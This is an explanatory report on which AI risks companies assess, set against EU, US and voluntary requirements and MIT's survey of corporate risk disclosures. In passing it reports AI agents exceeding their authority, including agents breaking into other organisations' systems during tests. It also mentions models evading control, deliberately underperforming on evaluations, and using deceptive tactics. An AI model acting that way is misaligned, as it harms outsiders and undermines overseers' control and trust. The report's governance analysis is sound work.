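# Which risks companies assess in AI governance: near-term harms and long-range risks

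## What a corporate AI risk assessment is

An AI risk assessment is a company's documented process for identifying, rating and treating the harms that an AI model or system could cause. Many firms call it an AI impact assessment, though governments and companies disagree about whether the two names mean the same thing. A company typically runs one before it releases a model, buys an AI tool or puts an existing tool to a new use. At the end, the company decides whether to go ahead with the project, go ahead with safeguards, or stop. It also enters the risks in its risk register, which lists each recognised risk with its rating, owner and treatment.

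A developer is a company that trains or builds an AI model or system. A deployer uses an AI system in its own work or in services to customers. Many companies are both, because they build their product on another firm's general-purpose model, which is a model that can do many kinds of task. The few companies that make the most capable general-purpose models are called frontier developers. Most other sizeable companies are now deployers. *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), by Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, cites McKinsey research that found 88% of companies used AI in at least one business function in 2025, up from 78% a year earlier.

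Companies tend to give the work to people who already handled privacy and legal compliance. *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Fuelle and Sentinella, 2025) describes a survey of more than 670 people in 45 countries by the IAPP, a professional association that originally focused on privacy. Half of AI governance staff worked in ethics, compliance, privacy or legal teams. When IAPP (2025) asked which functions had taken on, or would take on, extra responsibility for AI governance, 57% named privacy and 55% legal, against 25% for product development. Many firms add AI questions to their existing privacy questionnaire, which saves time but means the form starts from questions about personal data.

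### The four steps

The most detailed account of how companies assess AI risks is *AI Governance Behind the Scenes* (Berrick, 2024), based on six months of interviews and workshops by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection non-profit. In spring 2024, the Forum began by reviewing companies' public governance documents and listing triggers and considerations. More than 20 member companies from software, travel, financial services and other sectors discussed these at a workshop that summer. One-to-one meetings followed, bringing the total to over 60 companies, all anonymous.

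Participants were probably somewhat more candid because they were anonymous. The study is qualitative, and Berrick writes "many organizations" or "some organizations" without giving percentages. The idea for the study came from a network of senior privacy staff, and most participants were the Forum's members and contacts, so their companies are likely to have better-organised programmes than average.

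Berrick found four common steps, but companies do not always take them in the same order. Suppose an HR department wants to buy a tool that ranks job applicants.

In this example, the purchase request triggers the assessment. A legal duty, a new product, a new use for an existing system or a worry about reputation can also trigger one. Many companies assess the same system before a team may start building it, again around launch, and again after a significant change to the model.

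To gather information on the model and the system, the HR department fills in a questionnaire, ideally with help from engineers and lawyers. The questionnaire covers how the supplier trained the model and on what data, what the tool cannot do, who will use it, in which countries and languages, and whether the applicants include people from vulnerable groups. Most companies ask about unintended uses as well as intended ones. Some examine well-known suppliers less closely. Some also let a single assessment cover several "comparable" uses, although nobody has settled which uses count as comparable.

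**Weighing risks and benefits.** Reviewers commonly rate a risk as the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity, sort the results into high, medium and low, and set them against the expected benefits in a matrix. The typical questions that Berrick lists cover discrimination, accuracy, leaks of regulated data, infringement of individual rights, and the effects of failure or misuse on users and the people the system makes decisions about. The misuse question therefore leaves out a stranger whom a criminal attacks with the system's help. The possible benefits include replacing "some expensive expert skill", but the harms do not include the expert's lost income, although Berrick notes that many companies try to consider labour issues.

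**Choosing and testing treatments.** The company might require a recruiter to review every rejection, restrict what the tool may decide, secure the data, or measure the tool's performance separately for different groups of applicants. It then tests the tool again. The remaining risk, called residual risk, has to fall within the company's risk appetite, which is the amount of risk it is willing to accept. A company's appetite can differ by type of risk. One company told Berrick that it had no tolerance for cybersecurity risk but would accept some risk in lending to teenagers. High-risk cases may go to a committee or the chief executive.

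In principle, a company can refuse a project in any of these cases. But Berrick reports that risk managers who call a use very risky may meet resistance, and that leadership may ask them to focus on safeguards instead. When that happens, the company uses the assessment to decide how to go ahead with the project and barely considers whether it should.

### Where companies get stuck

Suppliers often cannot or will not answer a deployer's questions. A training set may be too large for anyone to describe its biases, and some of a model's workings are opaque even to its maker. Other suppliers refuse in order to protect commercial secrets. Sometimes the deployer's only contact is a salesperson who does not know the answer, or a vendor who built the product on a third company's model and never got the information either. Several companies said that suppliers had become more forthcoming, and one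 had some success by pointing to its own legal obligations and the supplier's reputation. This approach works better for a bank, whose regulator expects such questions, than for a firm in a lightly regulated industry.

Companies also struggle to anticipate risks. The catalogue of known AI risks is long and growing, a general-purpose model has too many uses to list, and people change how they use a system over time. Estimating likelihood therefore becomes guesswork. Berrick observed that organisations may concentrate on the risks they know best, such as unfairness in automated decisions, or on those that threaten the business, such as the loss of trade secrets.

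Companies also have difficulty knowing when a risk is low enough. A company can test a chatbot, add safeguards and see far fewer stereotypes in its answers, but still not know whether the result will hold with real customers. Some risks have no standard measure. A risk is checkable when there is an agreed test, a threshold and obtainable data, so that a second person could verify the result. Few AI risks fully meet that standard. Even for bias, which companies have measured for years, the right metric depends on the context and on which groups the assessor compares.

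Newer surveys cover more companies in less detail. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO examined 2,972 mostly large companies in 11 sectors and found that 72% report no AI impact assessment. This figure measures disclosure, so a firm that assesses every system and publishes nothing would count among the 72%. A language model read the companies' annual reports, policies and web pages and recorded an answer only where the text stated it explicitly, and analysts spot-checked at least a tenth of the sample. Companies could correct their entries, but the report thanks only 14 for actively sharing their practices. Fowler (2026), in *The human cost of the AI governance gap*, writes that the 72% conduct no assessments, which the data can't show. She adds that data protection and privacy assessments are the most common kinds among companies that report any, which fits what the IAPP found about who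 does the work.

Companies report higher figures when surveyed directly. The insurance broker Gallagher found that 44% of organisations had conducted AI impact assessments, according to Risk & Insurance's *AI Training Surges Across Organizations, but Governance Frameworks Lag Behind*. A PwC survey of chief executives found that 51% of companies had formalised their approach to AI risk. The IAPP found that 77% of organisations were working on AI governance, but "working on" is vague, and its respondents had chosen to answer a questionnaire about governance. These figures suggest that a large share of companies, quite possibly a majority, do no meaningful assessment.

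None of them shows how good the assessments are or gives reason to think that Berrick's three difficulties have gone away. The IAPP survey gives some support for the third difficulty, since more than half of respondents named a lack of tangible metrics as an obstacle to reporting on AI governance. However, the survey dates from spring 2024, so it is no newer than Berrick's study.

### Assessing a model and assessing a use

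Berrick briefly notes that deployers worried about people's data in the systems they use, while developers worried about risks in building the model. The difference goes further, because the two kinds of company assess different things.

A developer assesses a model before knowing who will use it or for what. The developer can inspect the training data, test for dangerous abilities, change the model's behaviour through further training and hold back a release. Some developers publish the results in a system card, a report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Berrick gives OpenAI's card for GPT-4o as an example and calls the practice nascent. Frontier developers may also set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they say they will require stronger safeguards. The EU AI Act calls some of these risks systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks specific to the most capable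 general-purpose models.

A deployer assesses one particular use of an AI system. An HR department that uses one to rank job applicants knows which jobs it is filling, who applies, how a wrongful rejection would harm an applicant, and whether recruiters read the rankings. No developer could know these things in advance. But the department cannot see the training data, and it lacks the staff and access to find out whether the underlying model could help someone make a pathogen.

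A deployer's assessment can list only a few risks and still be adequate. An employer assessing an applicant-ranking tool can probably leave out bioweapons, provided that an upstream supplier has assessed that risk and the employer has checked that it did. Leaving out discrimination would be a defect, whatever the supplier's system card reports. The choice of risks is harder when a deployer retrains a model on its own data or gives it access to email and payment systems, because this changes what the system can do and the developer's tests no longer fully cover it.

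### Near-term harms and long-range risks

Companies mostly look for near-term harms, which already occur in identifiable cases and which an assessor can look for in a given system. The usual examples are discrimination, privacy loss and error. A long-range risk is one whose worst outcomes have few or no precedents, or one that builds up across many companies, though milder forms may already occur. The term usually covers the worst forms of misuse, in which people deliberately use an AI system to do harm. It also covers misalignment, in which an AI system pursues ends or uses means that its developers or users did not intend or authorise. Economic disruption is included too, in which AI takes away or worsens people's work, income or bargaining power, within a firm or across an economy.

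These definitions depend on precedent and on whether anyone can trace the harm to a system, but the words sound like dates, which causes confusion. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found that AI ethics researchers had mixed four separate dimensions in their use of the two labels: how advanced the AI systems are, how soon the effects arrive, how certain the effects are and how extreme they are. Even a single author could switch between these dimensions. One definition they examined, for example, identified near-term issues by date, as those society already faces, but long-term issues by capability, as those that arise mainly with much more advanced AI.

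Prunkl and Whittlestone gave an example of the resulting confusion. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon, but Bostrom's argument did not depend on when it would arrive. They also worried that a two-way split hides some risks, above all the lasting effects of present-day systems, such as inequality that today's algorithms might make permanent. They did not claim that the labels are meaningless. The dimensions tend to be correlated, since anyone who cares most about extreme outcomes will usually have to accept more speculation.

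They were writing about how academics choose research topics. A company can combine the two timing dimensions, but it also needs one they did not include, which is who bears the harm. Economists call the part of a harm that falls on people other than the company causing it an external cost. The table shows five risks rated on the resulting four dimensions. Each entry is a judgement and stands for a range.

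| Risk | Time | Severity | Certainty | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Now | Serious for each person; wide if one tool screens thousands | High; assessors can compare outcomes between groups | Applicants and customers; the company too, if they sue |
| Fraud | Now | Mostly limited per victim, large in total | High that it happens; low on which AI system helped | Victims and their banks |
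| Bioweapon misuse | Tests of capability now; the feared attack lies ahead, if it comes | Extreme | Low | The general public |
| Agent exceeding its authority | Now, in milder forms | From a deleted file to a break-in; possibly far worse with more capable systems | Medium; cases exist, but the rate in a given deployment is unknown | The deployer and outsiders whose systems the agent reaches |
| Job loss | Partly now, building over years | Serious for each worker; severe for a region or trade if widespread | Disputed, because other causes are hard to rule out | Workers and public budgets |

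Fraud and bioweapon development are both misuse but have almost nothing else in common, so a company that gives "misuse" a single rating will get at least one of them badly wrong. A risk's timescale can also change. When Prunkl and Whittlestone wrote in 2020, agents (AI systems that take actions such as running code or sending messages) could exceed their authority only in fairly modest ways. By the summer of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. An assessor who classed that risk as "long-term" in 2020 and never reviewed it would now have the timescale wrong.

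Job loss is the hardest risk to label as near-term or long-range, because some of it may be happening already and its effects could last for decades. Fowler cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that almost 40% of jobs worldwide are exposed to AI, but an exposed job can change as easily as disappear. Companies seldom list job loss in their risk registers because of who bears the cost, as the cost column shows. An employer that uses AI to cut a team keeps the saving, while most of the loss falls on the people who leave and on whoever pays their benefits.

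## Which risks laws and standards require companies to assess

Far more companies use AI than are legally required to assess its risks. The laws usually name the harms in broad terms and leave the details to the company. The EU's AI Act has the widest reach. Most of its assessment duties concern high-risk systems, which are either part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or stand-alone tools for a sensitive field, such as hiring, education or credit. Separate duties apply to the most capable general-purpose models. In the United States, states and cities set the duties, which differ widely. The table lists the main laws and three voluntary standards that companies use to organise their assessments.

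| Instrument | Applies to | Risks named | Date in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Developers of high-risk systems | Health, safety, fundamental rights | 2 December 2027 (stand-alone systems); 2 August 2028 (systems in products) |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, some lenders and insurers | Fundamental rights | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Systemic risks; a voluntary code specifies four | 2 August 2025 |
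| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies that use automated hiring or promotion tools | Bias by sex, race and ethnicity | January 2023; enforcement began in July 2023 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers and deployers of tools that influence important decisions about people | None that a company must assess | 1 January 2027; a court order delays enforcement |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | Catastrophic risks: weapons, autonomous crime, loss of control | 1 January 2026 |
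| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Catastrophic risks | 1 January 2027 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Any organisation that chooses it | Harm to people, organisations and ecosystems | Published January 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organisation that chooses it | Effects on individuals, groups and societies | Published December 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Any organisation that chooses it | Effects on individuals, groups and societies | Published May 2025 |

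### High-risk systems in the EU

Article 9 of the AI Act requires developers, which the Act calls providers, to run a risk management process throughout a system's life (European Commission, *Article 9*, as amended to July 2026). They must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. They must estimate those risks under both intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and after release they must look for further risks in data from actual use. They must reduce the risks until the remaining risk is acceptable.

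The Act uses an unusual definition of misuse, which covers any use outside the intended purpose that could result from foreseeable human behaviour. The user need not intend harm, so a recruiter who treats an applicant ranking as a final decision would count. Deliberate criminal use could also count, but only if the developer could reasonably have foreseen it.

Paragraph 3 then excludes many risks by limiting Article 9 to those that the developer can reasonably reduce or eliminate through the system's design or development, or by providing adequate technical information. The developer of an applicant-ranking tool can retrain it if it ranks women too low, but redesigning the tool would do very little to stop an employer from buying it in order to dismiss half its recruiters. Paragraph 3 therefore probably excludes job loss in most cases. A lawyer could still argue that job loss is a fundamental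 rights risk, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes a right to engage in work and protection against unjustified dismissal.

Article 9 requires a developer to test the system before release, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance and suited to the system's purpose. The developer might, for example, set a limit on how far the selection rates for men and women may differ. The article doesn't specify a figure, so two developers of similar tools could set different limits. European standards may eventually narrow that choice.

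Developers of stand-alone systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and gave them another 16 months. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the fields affected.

The delay will last much longer for some systems. Under the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system already on the market before the new date is exempt from the high-risk duties unless its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A private employer could therefore keep using an applicant-ranking tool from 2026 for many years without anyone having assessed it under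 Article 9. The Omnibus also moved machinery into a group of products that Article 9 does not directly cover.

The amended Act should help some companies whose suppliers will not answer questions. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one, takes on the developer's duties. The original developer must then hand over technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The original developer can avoid these obligations by clearly specifying beforehand that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and many suppliers will presumably do so in their terms.

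### Fundamental rights assessments by deployers

The Act's main assessment duty for deployers covers only some of them. The European Commission's *Article 27* requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, and from private companies that provide public services, before they first use a stand-alone high-risk system, unless the system is for critical infrastructure. The duty also applies to any company that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Recital 96*, an explanatory passage of the Act, gives education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples of public services.

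On a literal reading, a private hospital that ranks applicants for nursing jobs must do the assessment, while a supermarket that uses the same tool to rank applicants for checkout jobs does not have to, even though the tool could discriminate equally in both. The supermarket may still need to do a data protection impact assessment, which the EU's general data protection law requires when processing personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk.

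A deployer that Article 27 does cover must describe:

- the process in which it will use the system;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to those groups;
- how people will oversee the system;
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

Article 27 requires much less evidence than Article 9. The deployer must describe the risks, taking the developer's information into account, but does not have to test anything. In similar cases it can rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the developer, though the developer's assessment may contain little information about a particular bank's customers.

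The Omnibus also made it easier for a deployer to reuse its data protection assessment in the fundamental rights assessment. The deployer may now refer to the relevant sections or copy them, and the EU's AI Office must produce a questionnaire that allows this. Companies can therefore keep adding AI questions to a privacy form, as many already do. They must still add the rights that a privacy form tends to miss, such as a job applicant's right not to be discriminated against, which an employer can violate even if it handles her data perfectly.

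### General-purpose models with systemic risk

Article 55 applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of *Article 55*, developers must evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release and use.

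Article 55 does not list the risks. The list comes from a code that a group of independent experts drafted and that companies may choose to sign. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, specify four risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that the model makes easier or more destructive;
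- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure;
- harmful manipulation, in which someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

Loss of control is the extreme form of misalignment, and the other three risks are mostly forms of misuse. A developer that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. It could in principle defend a different list of risks, but would need a good reason to leave out any of the four.

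Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. They begin with five broad types of risk: those to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They list candidates using what they know about the model and similar models, records of serious incidents and near misses, and information from the AI Office and its scientific advisers. They then examine the nature of each candidate and its possible sources, such as what the model can do, how it tends to behave, which tools it can use and how many people use it. A candidate counts as a systemic risk only if it meets three conditions taken from the Act. It must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model.

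When signatories compile their candidate risks, they must draw on the code's list of examples, which includes discrimination, privacy, the environment, public mental health, democratic processes and the concentration of power. The code reverses the usual order of priorities in corporate assessments, because a frontier developer must always assess whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon but can consider discrimination and conclude that it is not a systemic risk of that model.

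The list of examples also includes "economic security", so a signatory cannot dismiss economic harm as outside the code. Widespread job loss could fit under risks to society as a whole. It would tend to increase with the model's capabilities and number of users, and it could be hard to reverse, which are all signs of a systemic risk under the code. Signatories should also extrapolate from current adoption rates when they identify risks, under the preamble.

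But the code does not define "economic security" or mention jobs or wages in its lists of risks. In EU policy the phrase usually refers to supply chains, critical technology and dependence on foreign powers. A signatory could assess those and never consider employment. It could also argue that older and cheaper models can already do much of the work that would be displaced, so the job losses are not specific to the most advanced models. This argument gets weaker as new models do work that older ones could not. I expect an assessor could justify either including economic disruption or leaving it out, so the choice would depend on how willing they were to assess it.

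### The evidence that the code requires

For each systemic risk it identifies, a signatory must develop scenarios of how the harm could happen, gather information, evaluate the model and estimate the risk. Samwald and colleagues list literature reviews, incident databases and forecasts among the acceptable ways to gather information. Because these methods don't require tests, it is harder for a signatory to exclude a risk for lack of a benchmark.

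Under the code, another team should be able to reproduce an evaluation's results. Testers have to draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the attackers in the scenario could, and allow for the possibility that the model deliberately performs badly. They should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards and enough time to test it. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks.

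The code specifies four of the risks to assess and much of the method, but the signatory decides how much risk is acceptable. It divides each risk into levels, sets out the safeguards each level would require, and estimates when a future model will exceed the highest level its models have reached so far. These levels resemble the capability thresholds that frontier developers had already adopted. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the process as one that developers repeat until every identified risk is acceptable.

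### The United States

New York City's Local Law 144 covers the narrowest risk of any law in the table. An employer may not use an automated tool to make or substantially assist hiring or promotion decisions unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares results by sex, race and ethnicity, and the employer publishes a summary. The law does not require checks for bias by age or disability, and it sets no threshold for differences between groups at which a tool fails. An employer could publish a poor result and keep using the tool, although it might then face a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

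Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required deployers of high-risk systems to run a risk management programme, carry out an annual impact assessment and take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. On 14 May 2026, before the act took effect, the governor signed SB 26-189 to replace it. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the new act drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) reports that it also drops the impact assessment and the risk management programme.

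The replacement applies when a tool that processes personal data materially influences a decision about someone's access to education, a job, housing, finance, insurance, healthcare or essential government services. According to Mondaq's *Colorado's Proposed ADMT Rules* (2026), the tool's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. Developers must tell deployers the tool's purpose, its limitations and, as far as they know, what kinds of data trained it. Deployers must tell people the tool is being used, explain an adverse decision within 30 days, let people correct false data, and offer human review where commercially reasonable.

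An employer can do all of this without checking whether its tool discriminates. It might discover a pattern of discrimination if enough rejected applicants request a review, but only after the harm has happened. Existing discrimination law still applies, so a careful employer has reason to test the tool.

The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but it is uncertain when enforcement will begin. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reported in late November that Colorado had adopted final rules. The AI company xAI has sued to block the act, and had 28 days after the rules were adopted to ask for an injunction. A court order bars the attorney general from enforcing the act until 14 days after the court decides xAI's motion.

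California's SB 53 concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

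Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they assess these risks, including the thresholds they use. They must summarise the results of their assessments when they release a new frontier model. The framework must also cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the controls on it. This matters because a company may use a model internally for months before any customer does.

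The definition excludes a great deal of misuse. If a model helped thousands of fraudsters steal modest sums from a million people, the losses could exceed $1 billion, but no single incident would come close to that. The definition also excludes mass unemployment, because it is neither property damage nor a single incident.

The National Law Review's *Colorado's Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* (2026) groups New York's RAISE Act and a law Illinois passed in July 2026 with SB 53. All three focus on catastrophic risks from a small number of developers, though their scope and thresholds differ. The article contrasts them with state laws on specific uses, such as companion chatbots and deepfakes, and treats Colorado's act as a departure from both.

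### What the voluntary standards leave open

The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US government's standards institute, divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It describes the qualities of a trustworthy system, including safety, security, privacy and fairness. NIST explicitly declines to say how much risk a company should tolerate. A 2024 supplement on generative AI lists twelve risks, including easier access to information about chemical and biological weapons, but not job loss. A company can follow the framework and still decide for itself which of the twelve matter to its systems.

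ISO/IEC 42001 is a management standard, and an outside auditor can certify that a company meets it. It separates two tasks that many firms combine. A risk assessment covers what could go wrong for the company's AI objectives, while an impact assessment covers the consequences for individuals, groups and societies. This separation is useful because a harm can be severe for outsiders but do little damage to the company. The standard's guidance gives employment opportunities as an example of an economic effect on society, so a company that wants to assess job loss can cite a recognised source.

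The company still decides which parts of its business the management system covers, sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and explains which of the standard's suggested controls it has left out. A certificate shows that the company's process meets the standard, but a customer who wants to know whether the company assessed a particular risk has to read the assessment. ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on how to carry out and document an impact assessment, including how to consider foreseeable misuse, but it sets no requirements or pass-or-fail threshold.

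Colorado's 2024 act would have given companies a defence if they followed a recognised framework, such as NIST's or ISO/IEC 42001, and found and fixed violations themselves. The new act does not offer this defence, according to the law firm Jones Walker, which still advises companies that built programmes around these frameworks to keep them.

### Who has to assess what

People often say that the law has a few frontier developers assess misuse and loss of control, while most deployers assess rights and safety in their own use of AI. This is roughly right for frontier developers. SB 53 names weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and loss of control in its definition of catastrophic risk, and the EU code requires signatories to assess similar risks. Article 55 is vaguer and refers only to systemic risks. Only the code requires companies to assess manipulation, and neither the code nor SB 53 requires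 them to assess ordinary fraud.

The law requires less assessment from deployers than this description suggests. Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the developer, not the deployer, to assess risks to rights and safety in a particular use. Article 27 requires an assessment from a minority of deployers, and only for fundamental rights. New York City requires an audit for a few kinds of bias in one field, and Colorado requires no assessment. Privacy law in the EU and California fills part of the gap. California's rules require some businesses to assess the risks of automated tools that make significant decisions. But a company that uses AI to write software, answer customers or draft contracts may well have no legal duty to assess anything beyond its handling of personal data.

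The largest gap in these requirements involves agents. Suppose a wholesaler gives an agent access to its email and payment systems to handle invoices. The model's developer may have assessed loss of control, and if it signed the EU code, it should have tested the model with tools like those it expects customers to use. But it could not have tested this wholesaler's permissions, suppliers and payment limits. Articles 9 and 27 of the AI Act do not apply, because paying invoices is not a high-risk use. Colorado's act does not apply either, because the agent makes no decision about anyone's access to a job, a loan or a service. Only the wholesaler can assess whether the agent might pay the wrong people, and none of these laws requires it to do so.

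## Which risks companies say they face

Most companies can therefore choose which AI risks to assess, and outsiders can't read the risk registers that record their choices. Researchers have instead studied what companies publish, such as annual reports, AI policies and filings to regulators. These documents are a rougher guide than a register because a company may publish less than it knows, but researchers can use them to compare hundreds of companies.

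### The MIT study of 200 companies

The most detailed evidence comes from *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study by MIT's FutureTech research group. It covers 200 of the world's largest listed companies: the 100 with the highest market value on 15 December 2025, and another 100 drawn at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. The researchers searched each company's website, used AI agents to look for documents elsewhere, and retrieved its latest annual report. After screening nearly 14,000 search results, they kept 539 documents. About two-fifths were annual reports, and the rest included sustainability reports, corporate policies and statements of AI principles.

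The researchers then searched the documents for 165 terms, such as "artificial intelligence", "algorithmic bias" and "AI job loss", and extracted 7,085 passages. They used a language model to classify whether each passage acknowledged a risk and, if so, which of the 24 risks in MIT's AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that combines 74 earlier lists. Any public statement in which a company recognised that an AI risk exists or is relevant counted as an acknowledgement, even if it described no response. Product descriptions did not count, nor did general remarks about privacy that the company had not linked to AI. A human reviewer then reviewed the evidence for every company and risk and made the final decision.

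Human coders found it hard to agree on what counts as an acknowledgement. The researchers compared the model with human coders on 500 passages, using a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. On whether a passage acknowledged any risk, agreement between two humans ranged from 0.43 to 0.72, and agreement between the model and a human ranged from 0.64 to 0.88. The final review should have removed many false positives, but it was less likely to catch statements that the search terms or the model had missed, so the results are probably somewhat too low.

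Although the standard for an acknowledgement was generous, 32 of the largest 100 companies acknowledged no AI risks. The 100 companies acknowledged an average of 2.9 of the 24 risks. More than half of their acknowledgements concerned the first five risks in the table. The table also includes six of the less common risks, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Risk | Largest 100 companies | Largest 1,000 companies (estimate) | 13 general-purpose developers |
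|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 18.5% (12.4 to 24.6) | 85% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 16.1% (10.3 to 21.9) | 62% |
| Fraud and scams | 29% | 11.0% (6.2 to 15.8) | 46% |
| Loss of privacy | 26% | 11.6% (6.6 to 16.6) | 69% |
| Devaluation of human creativity | 25% | 10.6% (5.8 to 15.4) | 69% |
| Security vulnerabilities in AI systems | 15% | 2.4% (1.5 to 6.4) | 69% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | 0.4% (0.4 to 3.1) | 31% |
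| Inequality and unemployment | 3% | 3.0% (0.2 to 5.8) | 8% |
| Misalignment | 2% | 0.2% (0.2 to 2.9) | 15% |
| Risks from several AI agents interacting | 1% | 0.1% (0.1 to 2.8) | 8% |
| Power centralization | 0% | 0.0% (0.0 to 2.7) | 0% |

The estimates for the largest 1,000 companies are weighted. Each of the largest 100 counts once, and each of the randomly chosen 100 counts nine times because those 100 represent the 900 companies ranked 101 to 1,000. For example, 41 of the largest 100 companies and 16 of the random 100 mentioned discrimination, so the estimate is 41 + (9 × 16) = 185 companies in 1,000, or 18.5%. By the same method, Saeri and colleagues estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 companies acknowledged no AI risk, with a confidence interval of 54% to 70%.

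Estimates for rare risks can come from only one or a few companies. An estimated 0.9% of the largest 1,000 companies acknowledged the risk that competition leads developers to neglect safety, though none of the largest 100 did. That estimate comes entirely from Wolters Kluwer, an information services company, which warned in an e-book that some AI vendors might cut corners to stay competitive. The 3% figure for inequality and unemployment comes from six companies, three in each half of the sample.

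Companies tend to name risks close to their own business. Among the 100 largest companies, 52% of finance companies acknowledged fraud, and 67% of information companies, which include software, media and telecoms firms, acknowledged the devaluation of creativity. Of the 11 chemical and pharmaceutical companies, seven acknowledged discrimination but none mentioned fraud or cyberattacks. Oil, car, food and other manufacturers acknowledged an average of only 0.6 risks each. These groups are small, so one company can move a percentage by several points. Saeri and colleagues found no correlation between how often companies acknowledged a risk and how severe experts rated it.

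### What the 13 developers acknowledged

Of the 13 general-purpose developers among the largest 100 companies, 11 acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only IBM and Alphabet, Google's parent company, acknowledged misalignment. The quoted Alphabet statement, from a May 2024 safety framework, says only that protecting against misaligned AI may require additions to the framework. IBM lists several ways an AI agent's actions could be misaligned, including using deceptive tactics and misapplying goals in new situations. It also lists people using an agent for something it was not built to do, which most researchers would not call misalignment.

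These 13 companies are a poor sample of frontier developers. They include AMD, Samsung, Salesforce and China Mobile, which build general-purpose models but are better known for other products. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek are missing because the sample covers only publicly traded companies.

The study also left out system cards because they describe individual models, and the researchers wanted to study company governance. Developers normally report misalignment tests in system cards, so a developer could test every model for deception, publish all the results, and still be counted as not acknowledging the risk.

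Some statements about AI agents also fell into other categories. Salesforce warned that its AI might send emails that a sales manager had not reviewed or approved. The study classed this as a loss of human agency, though a company using the agent might well record it as the agent exceeding its authority. The 2% for misalignment therefore probably understates how many companies have noticed that an AI system might act without authorisation, but it would take a great many such cases to bring the figure near the 41% for discrimination.

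### Who companies expect to be harmed

Of the largest companies, 35% acknowledged "weapons and cyberattacks" as a risk, but we can't tell from this figure how many had catastrophic misuse in mind, because the category covers biological weapons, autonomous weapons and ordinary malware. A company may also mention cyberattacks because it expects to be the victim, not because it worries that its AI might help an attacker.

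Saeri and colleagues quote four companies in this category. Google and Microsoft describe attacks that their own models could enable. T-Mobile warns that attackers with AI tools will make its security incidents harder to detect and recover from, and PepsiCo expects AI to increase its exposure to malware. The researchers picked these quotations as illustrations, so the even split between attacks enabled by a company's models and attacks against the company doesn't show how common each concern is.

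Eight of the 35 companies that acknowledged the risk of cyber misuse develop general-purpose models. Some of the other 27 may sell chips or cloud computing to developers and worry about what their customers build. But when a bank or a soft drinks company mentions AI-enabled cyberattacks, it most likely means attacks on itself. This indirect evidence suggests that most acknowledgements of cyber misuse describe a threat to the company.

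The quotations about fraud fit the same pattern. National Bank of Canada, JPMorgan and Coinbase describe fake identities, Blackstone describes criminals who impersonate its employees, and Applied Materials describes more convincing phishing emails. Customers would bear some of these losses, but none of the five companies describes its own AI helping a fraudster. The mining company Vale similarly warns that fake news and deepfakes could spread false claims about it.

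A company should assess the risk of attacks from outside. But if it records misuse only as an outside attack, it will probably give the risk to its security team. That team might buy better phishing filters without anyone checking whether a criminal could use the company's own customer service agent to extract account details.

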